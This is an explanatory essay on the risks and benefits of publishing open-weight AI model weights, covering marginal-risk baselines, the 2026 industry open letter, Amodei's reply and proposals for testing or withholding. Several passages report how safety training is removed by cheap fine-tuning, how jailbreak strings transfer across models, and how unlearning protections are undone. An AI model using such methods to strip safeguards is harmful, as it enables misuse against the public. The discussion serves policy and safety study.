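# Risk categories and counterfactual baselines in debates over releasing open-weight AI models

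## What it means to release a model's weights

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Llama, DeepSeek and Kimi are well-known examples. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, stays on machines that its developer or a partner company controls, and the public can only send it requests. Researchers, companies and governments have argued since 2019 about whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models. Supporters expect release to help research, competition and people who don't want to depend on a few large companies. Critics worry that criminals, terrorists or hostile states could misuse the models, since published weights cannot be recalled.

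### Weights, fine-tuning and two kinds of access

A language model turns a prompt into a response through a very long series of calculations, and the weights are the numbers that determine those calculations. Nobody writes them by hand. According to a report on open models by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, a developer produces them by training the model on examples, which for a large language model means trillions of fragments of text. The resulting files cost a great deal to make and almost nothing to copy. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the computing cost of training Meta's Llama 2 family at around $6 million.

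Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it further, which is called fine-tuning. This takes far less money, skill and computing power than building a model from scratch. A team in Taiwan, for instance, can fine-tune a general model on local text. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and more fine-tuning can undo that training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites one research team that removed the safety training from a large Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken refusals.

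The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026 shows the difference between using a model as a service and holding a copy. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI offered the model on 23 October through its own apps and its API (application programming interface, which lets other software send prompts and receive responses) and promised the weights by 4 November. For those twelve days, every prompt passed through a service that Moonshot ran, so the company could log or filter requests, ban a customer or switch the model off. Moonshot then posted the weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that anyone could deploy the model independently. Moonshot has none of those controls over copies that other people run.

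A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to do most of its safety work beforehand. Moonshot, for example, cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Filters outside the model are of little use once the weights are public because, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out, a user can trivially disable them.

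A developer can release a model's weights and also sell access to the model as a service. Amazon, for example, sells access to its Ergo model through its cloud platform and also lets customers download it (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). A model is closed when its developer does not make the weights available for download.

### Open weights and open source

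People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes the two terms. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained weights, while an open-source model also comes with its training data and code, so that others can study how it was made and rebuild it. The OLMo models from the research institute Ai2 meet the open-source standard. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, with much but not all of their data published.

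Full openness is rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Exceptions outside that list include a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. Without the data, outside researchers cannot trace a model's biases to their origin or check whether it did well on a test because the answers were in its training text.

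For misuse it matters much less. A person who wants to strip out refusals or run a model unobserved needs the weights and has no need of the training data. This is why the safety dispute is mostly about weights, and why Kapoor and colleagues define an open model by the wide availability of its weights alone, even if the licence restricts its use. (The quarrel over who may use the word "open" has a life of its own.)

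Licences vary a good deal. Lambert notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen have licences that allow nearly anything, while Kimi K3's requires large businesses that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement. Some licences forbid particular uses, but these clauses seem unlikely to stop a determined misuser. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it.

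### Five properties of open-weight models

Kapoor and colleagues name five ways in which open models differ from closed ones. Both the benefits and the risks follow from them.

The most obvious effect of releasing a model's weights is broader access. A developer may try to limit who downloads a model, by age or by profession, but such limits are hard to enforce. Hardware still limits who can run the larger models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with roughly three trillion parameters, is far too large for a home computer, so a user without data-centre hardware has to rent some.

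Besides fine-tuning a model, holders of its weights can customize it by storing the weights at lower precision so that it fits on a smaller machine, cutting out parts of it, or merging it with another model. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but they decide what customers may change.

Local use means that people can run the model on hardware they own or rent, without sending data to the developer.

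Critics worry most that releasing a model's weights is irrevocable. A developer can ask Hugging Face to take a model down, but people who have already downloaded it can keep their copies and pass them on. When the French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral model in 2023, it used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to ask for a takedown. Permanence also helps scientists who want to repeat earlier experiments. Closed developers regularly retire old models, and scientists can then no longer repeat experiments on them.

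Finally, weak monitoring means the developer does not see what people do with the model. Companies that host open models for others know which models they are running, so some oversight is possible there, but there is none when someone runs the model on a private machine.

A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can let it read patient records without showing them to any outside company, and NTIA names health care and finance as fields where this privacy matters. A fraudster who runs the same model at home has the same privacy. The developer cannot remove it for the fraudster alone, because any channel that let it monitor the fraudster's prompts would also expose the patients' records.

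Safeguards on closed models can also fail. Users trick these models into giving forbidden answers, and researchers have removed safeguards from a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, found that skilled attackers given ten attempts got past the safeguards of major models about half the time. But the developer of a closed model can fix a vulnerability for every user at once or cut off the customer who found it, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version, which people with bad intentions may not switch to.

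### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The dispute began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a family of four language models that are small by today's standards, with between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI feared mass-produced disinformation, so it held back the larger models and released them in stages until November. Kapoor and colleagues recount in their history of the debate that OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during this period.

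Stability AI published the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a filter against sexual images. Users easily bypassed the filter, and pornography made with offshoots of the model spread across the internet, some of it resembling real people who had not consented. In early 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence. The weights leaked almost at once, and two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to complain. Meta still published Llama 2 that July, and Mistral released its first open model in September.

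President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for a report on models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) delivered the report in 2024. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but that the government should build its capacity to monitor these models and to act if they became more dangerous. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

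That same month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best public system. Until then, most leading open models had been American or French. Other Chinese developers followed in 2025 with Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5. In August, OpenAI, which had once held back GPT-2, published the weights of gpt-oss.

By 2026, Chinese companies led in open models. The largest new open model in each of the first seven months of the year was Chinese, according to Hugging Face figures in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 华尔街见闻. Most of the open models with over 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in those months were adaptations of Chinese ones. Over the summer, Mozilla's technology chief Raffi Krikorian said, Washington "debated a ban and declined it". When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, Willison observed in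 *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that no model with open weights, or with weights soon to be released, had previously scored so highly against the best closed systems.

Several strong open-weight models are available as of early December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads in overall scores. Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December and compared it with other open models, including Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Europe's main open model is Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters. Mistral released its weights in late October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Google and OpenAI release some open models but keep their strongest ones closed, and Anthropic's Claude models are all closed. By Raschka's (2026) measure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the leading Chinese open models trail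 the leading closed models by about three months, and the leading American open models trail them by about six.

These models are a small fraction of those people share. Hugging Face hosts more than three million public models, over 170,000 of them derived from Alibaba's Qwen, according to another Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads, and those with more than 100 billion for 1%. Hardly anyone objects to the small ones. Özcan and colleagues argue for treating advanced open-weight models as a separate class for this reason, and the fiercest arguments are about the few most advanced releases.

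### Risk compared with what?

Three terms recur throughout the dispute. Absolute risk is the total risk of a harm in a given situation. Marginal risk is how much a release changes that risk, measured against a counterfactual baseline, which is the situation without the release.

The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on the baseline, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that after a developer publishes a model, the yearly chance of some disaster is 5 in 10,000. If the developer had kept that model closed while every other model stayed available, the chance would have been 4 in 10,000. With only web search and textbooks, and no modern AI at all, it would have been 1 in 10,000. The absolute risk is 5 in 10,000 whichever baseline is used. The marginal risk is 1 in 10,000 compared with a world that has the other AI models, and 4 in 10,000 compared with one that has only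 web search and textbooks.

Kapoor and colleagues, whose six-step framework made marginal risk a central idea in the debate, allow several baselines, including closed models and older technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar definition but warns that small increases can accumulate. Ten releases that each add 1 in 10,000 to the risk together add 10 in 10,000, though an assessor who judged them one at a time would call each increase minor. NTIA, which also adopted marginal risk, cautioned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another.

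Benefits need a baseline as well. A hospital gains little from published weights if it could get the same help from a closed service that it trusts with its records, but it may gain a lot if it has no such service. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that adding up marginal risks does not settle whether to publish, because their framework has no way to weigh risks against benefits.

Two people can therefore agree on everything Kimi K3.1 Pro can do and still disagree about whether Moonshot should have published it. They may be worried about different harms, such as fraud or engineered pandemics. They may also use different baselines, comparing the release with the models already on Hugging Face or with a world in which no developer publishes models this strong. And they may value the benefits very differently, including a hospital's privacy or a country's independence from foreign suppliers.

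## The case for open release

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American systems and which anyone could download for free. A ban was meant to prevent a crippling cyberattack and keep the American lead, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026). On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The copy Nvidia posted lists 25 signatories, and Microsoft counted more than 270 by 3 August. The letter contains most of the arguments that supporters of open release use, though some supporters have other reasons.

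### Cost, competition and control

The signatories first argue that open release widens access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which very few organisations can afford. Once a developer publishes weights, a startup or a university can build on them without paying for that training. The signatories add that most jobs don't need the strongest model. A company can run a small specialised model for routine work and pay for a frontier model (one of the most capable available) only when a problem needs it.

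There is decent evidence that open models save money. According to ITPro, the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that open models in 2025 routinely reached at least 90% of the performance of closed ones at much lower prices, yet closed models still had about 80% of usage. Their data came from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models and, according to MIT Sloan, handles about 1% of world spending on running AI models. Open-weight models have since overtaken closed ones on OpenRouter. The investor Tunguz found that they produced 69.1% of the text volume that could be classified as open or closed. OpenRouter's customers can switch models very easily, so this probably overstates the shift elsewhere.

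Better evidence comes from critics of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, treats these models as a security threat. It still found that American firms adopt them because they are cheap, customisable and competitive with leading American systems.

However, using free weights still costs money. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, points out that users pay for computing, engineering and checking instead of API fees. A cheap model that produces many false leads can cost more overall than an expensive one.

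If many companies can adapt and sell a model, they compete on price, and the signatories expect this competition to extend to chips, cloud services and applications. Michele Catasta, president of Replit, a coding platform that signed the letter, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which everyone in the business would welcome.

The signatories also say that open weights give customers control. A company that builds its work around a closed service worries that the provider will raise prices or retire the model. It may also worry that a government will force the model off the market, as the Trump administration effectively did for a time in June 2026 with two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The newsletter Resilient Cyber lists immunity from such orders among the attractions of Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2. Europeans have a similar worry about American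 suppliers. Mozilla's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025), an open letter that Mistral, Hugging Face and dozens of other organisations signed, presents open AI as a way for Europe to run its own technology.

But holding a copy of a model's weights gives a customer no control over later versions. Developers may stop publishing new versions or tighten the licence, and a customer with weights alone cannot rebuild the model from different data. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which argues for fully open models, calls this a possible "dead end". The House committees already saw signs of it: some new Chinese licences have stricter terms for large businesses, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

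### Defenders and single points of failure

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Developers cannot control weights after releasing them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories still reject prohibition because attackers will use advanced AI regardless, and defenders need comparably strong models to detect and simulate attacks.

Closed services can hinder defenders. Their safeguards may block legitimate requests because studying an attack looks much like planning one. Hugging Face ran into this that July, when closed models would not help it analyse a break-in. Some companies also cannot send private code or logs to an outside provider. Three days after the letter, Nvidia and others founded an alliance to build open security tools. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Nvidia urged policymakers to treat open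 models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

This shows that defenders gain something, but attackers get the same model, and the signatories don't measure who gains more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with the letter on access, competition and control, but thought attackers were at least as likely as defenders to gain more.

The signatories also argue that thieves can breach closed models, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. When a handful of providers serve everyone, each becomes a single point of failure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* agrees that open weights reduce this danger.

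Open models can have the same weakness, however. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Zhipu (now also called Z.AI), Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that a large share of applications may depend on a few open base models, so that one unnoticed flaw makes them all fail together. A flaw in Qwen, for example, could spread widely, since 170,000 public models are derived from it. Publishing weights protects customers when a provider goes down or withdraws a model, but protecting them against a shared defect requires several independently built models, open or closed.

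### What outsiders can learn from the weights

The signatories base much of their safety argument on outside scrutiny, reasoning that if more people can examine a model, they will find more faults and can build better safeguards.

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, identify which scientific questions require access to a model's weights. A closed model is enough to show that some model can do a task, but general conclusions are harder to draw from one. Providers update closed models, sometimes with large effects. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, their scores on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60%. OpenAI has since retired both of those GPT-3.5 versions. Closed services also add hidden instructions, filters and tools, so an outsider cannot tell which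 part of the system produced an answer. With downloaded weights, a researcher can keep using the same version and run it without these additions.

Outsiders need a model's weights to study its internal calculations, and they may need the training data as well. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Tse and colleagues add that red teams, testers who act as attackers, can tamper with an open model using the same tools as a real attacker.

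University researchers have a strong reason of their own to support open release. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, calls open models "a lifeline for academic research" in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026).

The scrutiny argument is strong for research, but it proves less about safety than the letter suggests. Researchers who examine Kimi's weights learn about Claude only where the two models share a fault. Outsiders can also catch some failures in closed models by using them. Casper and colleagues recount that in April 2025, outside evaluators without access to the weights found that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become excessively flattering after an update and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI was able to restore the previous version for all users because it had kept the weights private.

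### Is a model like open-source software?

The letter opens with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, who let anyone study and improve their code when most companies guarded theirs. Their software now supports most of the internet. The signatories conclude that transparency can be more secure than obscurity, and that AI may follow the same course. Meta had already relied heavily on this comparison when it published its Llama models, as a Lawfare article noted.

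The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) compares open-weight models to open-source software, a subject on which the foundation has some authority because it hosts many open-source projects. The paper cites estimates that 76% to 99% of commercial software codebases contain open-source components, and attributes this to the fact that anyone can inspect the code and fix its flaws.

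To repair open-source software, someone finds the faulty lines, a maintainer corrects them and publishes a new version, and users install it. Each of these steps is harder with model weights.

Unlike source code, which programmers write for people to read, a model's weights are billions of numbers. A tester can see that a model gives dangerous answers without knowing which numbers to change. Fine-tuning may improve the answers, but it is very different from correcting a line of code. The psychologist and AI critic Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, objects that people who have the weights can adjust a model somewhat but cannot work out how it came to be as it is. Bengio and colleagues, in the first *International AI Safety Report*, compare open-weight models to proprietary desktop software, which people can run on their own machines. They reserve the comparison with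 open source for models whose developers also publish the data and code.

Open-weight models also differ from open-source software in how they are funded. Artzi observes that open-source software depends on programmers' donated labour, whereas somebody has to pay for the hardware and energy used to train a model. If Chinese developers have built their models partly by distillation (training one model on another's outputs), then closed companies have paid some of the costs. The letter's signatories defend distillation as a long-standing technique and want the law to deal separately with unlawful copying. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found this the one surprising part of the letter.

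The most important step for safety is getting users to install the corrected version. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update, but it cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, which has over three million downloads a month, or make people who have copies replace them.

People who misuse models have less incentive to update than people who run open-source software, though supporters could reply that old versions of software also stay in use for years. Someone who runs a web server with a known security hole risks being hacked, and so has a strong reason to install the patch. A fraudster whose copy of a model has weak safeguards has a reason to keep it. New versions can therefore protect honest users from accidents but do very little about deliberate misuse, which is what critics of open release mostly fear.

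The comparison works better for the software around a model. The Linux Foundation stresses that an AI agent also includes a harness, the code that feeds the model information and lets it take actions. People can inspect and patch the harness like any other code. The foundation also accepts that openness alone does not guarantee trust. The legal scholars Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) would decide separately whether each component of an AI system should be open.

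### If others will publish anyway

Advocates of American open models often base their case on what other countries will do. In *6 months to live for open models*, published two weeks before the letter, Lambert (2026) wrote that a ban in the United States alone would achieve little, because criminals could easily keep using the banned model and only law-abiding companies would stop. Lambert also doubts that closed services are as safe as people assume, since outsiders got into Anthropic's Mythos even when access was at its most restricted. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* similarly suggests that restricting one provider may only limit who can easily get a capability, without controlling the capability itself.

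In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) grants that open models have no "kill switch" but argues that Chinese models will spread regardless, so the United States should develop safer ones and spread its methods through them. Under this plan, the government would promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models met set standards for performance and safety. The plan depends on safeguards that survive tampering, but Casper and colleagues warn that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning.

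Others want American models for the sake of research. In Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, the ATOM Project, which Lambert started, calls for leading American open models so that the country remains the centre of open AI research. Even the House committees recommend building an American alternative to the Chinese models. By November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), the administration was considering a rule requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese AI, which would discourage the practice without new restrictions.

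The word "China" does not appear in the July letter, although Chinese models had prompted it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, pointed out that the signatories were in an awkward position because President Xi Jinping had claimed the same cause of openness for China a week earlier.

### Who signed the letter

The first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral, Mozilla, Palantir and the Linux Foundation. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX joined later. Anthropic and Apple did not sign. Neither did Moonshot and DeepSeek, as expected for a letter about American leadership. It is more surprising that Ai2, which makes the fully open OLMo models, and the Open Source Initiative are missing. The initiative favours openness, and in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* it points to growing adoption, lower costs and people's wish for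 more control.

A company's position on open weights tends to follow from how it makes money, as Axios observed in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Nvidia sells chips, which every additional model needs. The closed developers among its big customers are trying to depend on it less, so Forlini thinks users of open models could one day become its main buyers. Hugging Face's business is hosting models, and Replit builds its product on models that other companies train. DoorDash, the food delivery company, also signed, and was one of three firms the House committees questioned about their use of Chinese models.

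It is harder to explain why OpenAI and Google signed, since both sell access to closed models. Forlini suspects that OpenAI doesn't want the government deciding which models a company may offer. Signing also required little of either company, because the letter calls on policymakers to fund computing power and shared datasets and to avoid "premature restrictions" but does not commit any signatory to publishing a model.

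The other side also has interests. Anthropic sells only closed models, and cheap open ones threaten its prices. Such interests don't make an argument wrong, and competition can lower prices whether or not Nvidia profits from it. They matter more when readers must rely on the signatories' word, as they must for the claim that openness favours defenders.

### Harms and baseline

Most of the harms the letter describes are structural: a few companies could control AI, customers could be locked in to one supplier, and critical services could fail together. The main misuse risk it discusses is cyberattack. It does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, and it calls for protections against "real and demonstrated harms", which would largely exclude disasters that have not yet happened.

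The signatories mostly compare open release with a world in which a few closed providers control advanced AI. Lambert and Hedlin compare it with a world in which other developers publish strong models anyway. A supporter of a particular release cannot use both comparisons. If similar open models are already available, another one adds little risk but also little benefit. If none are, the release may bring large benefits, but it also gives attackers something new.

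A national ban is different because American companies that obeyed it would lose the models, while criminals and foreign states could keep using them. The case for openness is strongest against such a ban, which the July letter warned about.

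## The case for testing or withholding the most capable models

Most critics of unrestricted release want developers to test the small number of very capable models before publishing them, and to keep the weights private if the results are bad enough. They are happy for developers to publish most models, and they do not want the national ban that the July 2026 letter warned about.

### The 2023 argument

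In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made this case early and thoroughly. They agreed that open release had done more good than harm so far, and they did not claim that any existing model was too dangerous to release. But they expected some models in the near future to carry risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits, and they argued that developers should not publish those models, "at least not initially".

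They defined a highly capable model as one that performs well across a broad range of mental tasks, often as well as a person or better. The extreme risks they had in mind were serious physical harm and disruption of things a society depends on, from causes such as a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. They avoided the term "frontier model" because the frontier keeps moving, and a model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous after better models have overtaken it.

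Seger and colleagues also thought that other arrangements could deliver many of the benefits of openness at less risk. Publishing weights, for instance, gives outside programmers more say in how AI develops but gives the general public very little say in how companies and governments use it. To give the public more say, they suggested regulation, oversight boards and citizens' assemblies. They doubted that developers would assess risks properly if left alone, since a company can choose friendly assessors. They therefore wanted governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough.

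### Amodei's two fears

Dario Amodei responded to the open letter on 27 July 2026 in a statement on Anthropic's website. Some people had accused the company of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has. That government could then gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people more deeply than ever before. This risk has almost nothing to do with open weights because, as Amodei points out, the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services.

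The lesser fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions. Amodei thinks open-weight models from any country may pose more of these risks than closed ones, because safeguards and monitoring are hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them. Banning American businesses from using them would not help, since such a ban is unlikely to cover terrorists and criminals.

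Amodei supports three measures. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. China can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so Amodei believes its developers cannot overtake American ones without American hardware. Amodei also wants action against industrial-scale distillation, which takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch and so weakens the effect of chip controls. By Amodei's account it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has defended distillation on the grounds that all intelligence learns from other intelligence. (Nvidia would also lose sales under tighter chip controls.)

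The remaining measure would require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei does not assume open models would do badly, and wants testing to determine whether they pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it.

This rule treats open and closed models alike, but it would affect them differently. Suppose tests find that two models, one open and one closed, could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. The closed model's developer can add filters, watch for misuse and still sell access, while the open model's developer would lose those controls once it published the weights. Unless that developer can remove the dangerous knowledge from the weights, a testing rule with any force would stop it from publishing.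 Amodei's statement gives no threshold for failure, and that threshold would decide how far the policy differs in practice from a ban on the strongest open models.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The argument from irreversibility is that a developer unsure whether a model is dangerous should wait, because it can publish the weights later but can do almost nothing about the copies once it has published them. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 is a mild example. If holding back the largest version was a mistake, the company corrected it within nine months.

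Developers have good reason to be unsure what a model can do, because testers can miss abilities and users can add new ones by fine-tuning the model or connecting it to other software. Seger and colleagues therefore want testers to try modifying a model for harmful purposes before its release. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025, and only OpenAI's report on gpt-oss described such tests. Other developers may have run them without reporting it.

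Even a government has trouble recalling published weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers. A similar order could not have switched off Kimi K3, because its weights are published. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they apply at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate because they are physical objects that few companies can make.

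Waiting is easier to correct than publishing, but a hospital that could have used the model during those six months permanently loses that benefit. Every release is irreversible, including those of the thousands of small models that nobody worries about, so irreversibility can justify withholding a model only when there is a real chance of severe harm. The argument is also much weaker if another company is about to publish something similar.

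Zvi Mowshowitz also argues in *AI #179 Part 2*, a July 2026 newsletter, that if dangerous models circulate without controls, governments will eventually respond by watching the people who might use them. He concludes that withholding the models would leave everyone freer. This argument is speculative, but it is a serious answer to people who assume that publishing is always the more liberal choice.

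### Attackers and defenders

The July letter claims that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Whether it does depends on several factors that Seger and colleagues take from earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe. Publishing gives attackers little help if they could have got the same knowledge elsewhere or cannot use it. It helps defenders a lot if many of them will work on a fix, a good fix exists, and the fix can reach everyone quickly.

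Ordinary software usually does well on these points, but Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that capable AI models do worse, partly because their flaws are hard to repair. Publishing one model can also make it easier to get past the safeguards of others. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used open models to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on GPT-4 and Claude.

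Amodei argues that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon capable of causing a pandemic, using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, for which Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. A vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics, whereas a software company can send a security update to millions of computers overnight. Giving attackers and defenders the same model may therefore speed up research on both sides without speeding up vaccine manufacturing.

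This worry is plausible, but Amodei does not present it as an established fact. Attackers have to do physical work too, and some defences don't depend on a vaccine, such as having DNA synthesis companies screen their customers' orders. The balance between attack and defence may also be better in cybersecurity, where fixes can be distributed faster.

Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle such questions, but that seems too hopeful. A test can show how much a model helps someone with a dangerous task, but it is much harder to test whether hospitals, vaccine makers and security teams will gain more from the same model over the following years.

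### Test, delay, vet or withhold

People who favour caution disagree about what a developer should do with a worrying model. Amodei proposes that the developer test the model and let the results determine what happens next. Özcan and colleagues put more of the burden on the developer, which they say should open a model only when there is credible evidence that it can manage the risks. If the tests are inconclusive, a developer could still publish the model under a lenient version of Amodei's rule but not under theirs.

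A different approach is to delay release, which leaves the model unchanged and helps only if others use the time to prepare for it. Seger and colleagues expect that some models will become safe to publish as defences improve. Mowshowitz predicted in July that open models would probably match the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos within a year, which would give software companies roughly that long to repair the flaws such models could find.

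A developer can also give some people access without publishing the weights. It might start with a small group of testers and widen access as it learns how people use the model. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service for twelve days before publishing the weights, but it had already promised a date for publishing them, which left little room to change its mind. Researchers who need to study a model's internal calculations could do so under supervision. Mowshowitz favours this option but warns against sending researchers download links, which is how Meta's first LLaMA model leaked. Seger and colleagues suggest that specialists could run a risky drug-discovery model in a controlled setting and make the resulting medicines available to everyone.

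Casper and colleagues describe more technical compromises. A developer can split a model between the customer's machine and the developer's own servers. The two parts have to communicate constantly, which slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden part. Another method lets customers run an encrypted model, but it is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, which are far smaller than the models in this dispute.

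None of these arrangements makes a customer independent of the supplier, and that independence is one of the main reasons people want open weights. The arrangements help researchers much more than they help a company or country that is afraid of losing access.

Others would set a level of capability above which nobody should publish weights, but it is hard to say where. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an essay written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, considers models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that publishing such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models had these abilities. Most of these deaths come from an added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like Covid-19, which the essay says killed around 30 million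 people. Exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths, so the estimate seems to imply an added chance closer to 0.3%. The essay stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

Although the essay puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, it advises people who worry about takeover not to campaign against release at this level. It argues that open models reduce the danger by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. It predicts that release will become harmful overall once models can greatly speed up AI research or can survive and copy themselves without human help. The conclusion depends heavily on the value of outside research, and the essay acknowledges that this benefit would shrink if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

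Mowshowitz takes the stricter view that frontier models with open weights are unsafe and "nothing can fix this". But Mowshowitz accepts that some people may think the danger is worth it, and admits that models have had to become more capable than expected before they were dangerous.

### Safeguards that survive release

The dispute would be much easier to settle if developers could publish a model without its dangerous abilities. Researchers have made some progress toward this, but nobody has shown that a safeguard can withstand a determined and well-equipped attacker.

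One approach is to train a finished model to resist tampering or to "unlearn" a subject. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of these methods often report strong resistance, but outside testers then undo the protection with much less effort. The most resistant methods tend to damage the model's general abilities.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, because the model never learns it. Researchers have used this approach to reduce models' knowledge of biological threats, though one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. It seems to work best for whole fields of science. It is less clear that it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Even a model that knows nothing about a subject may answer questions about it if the user supplies the right scientific papers.

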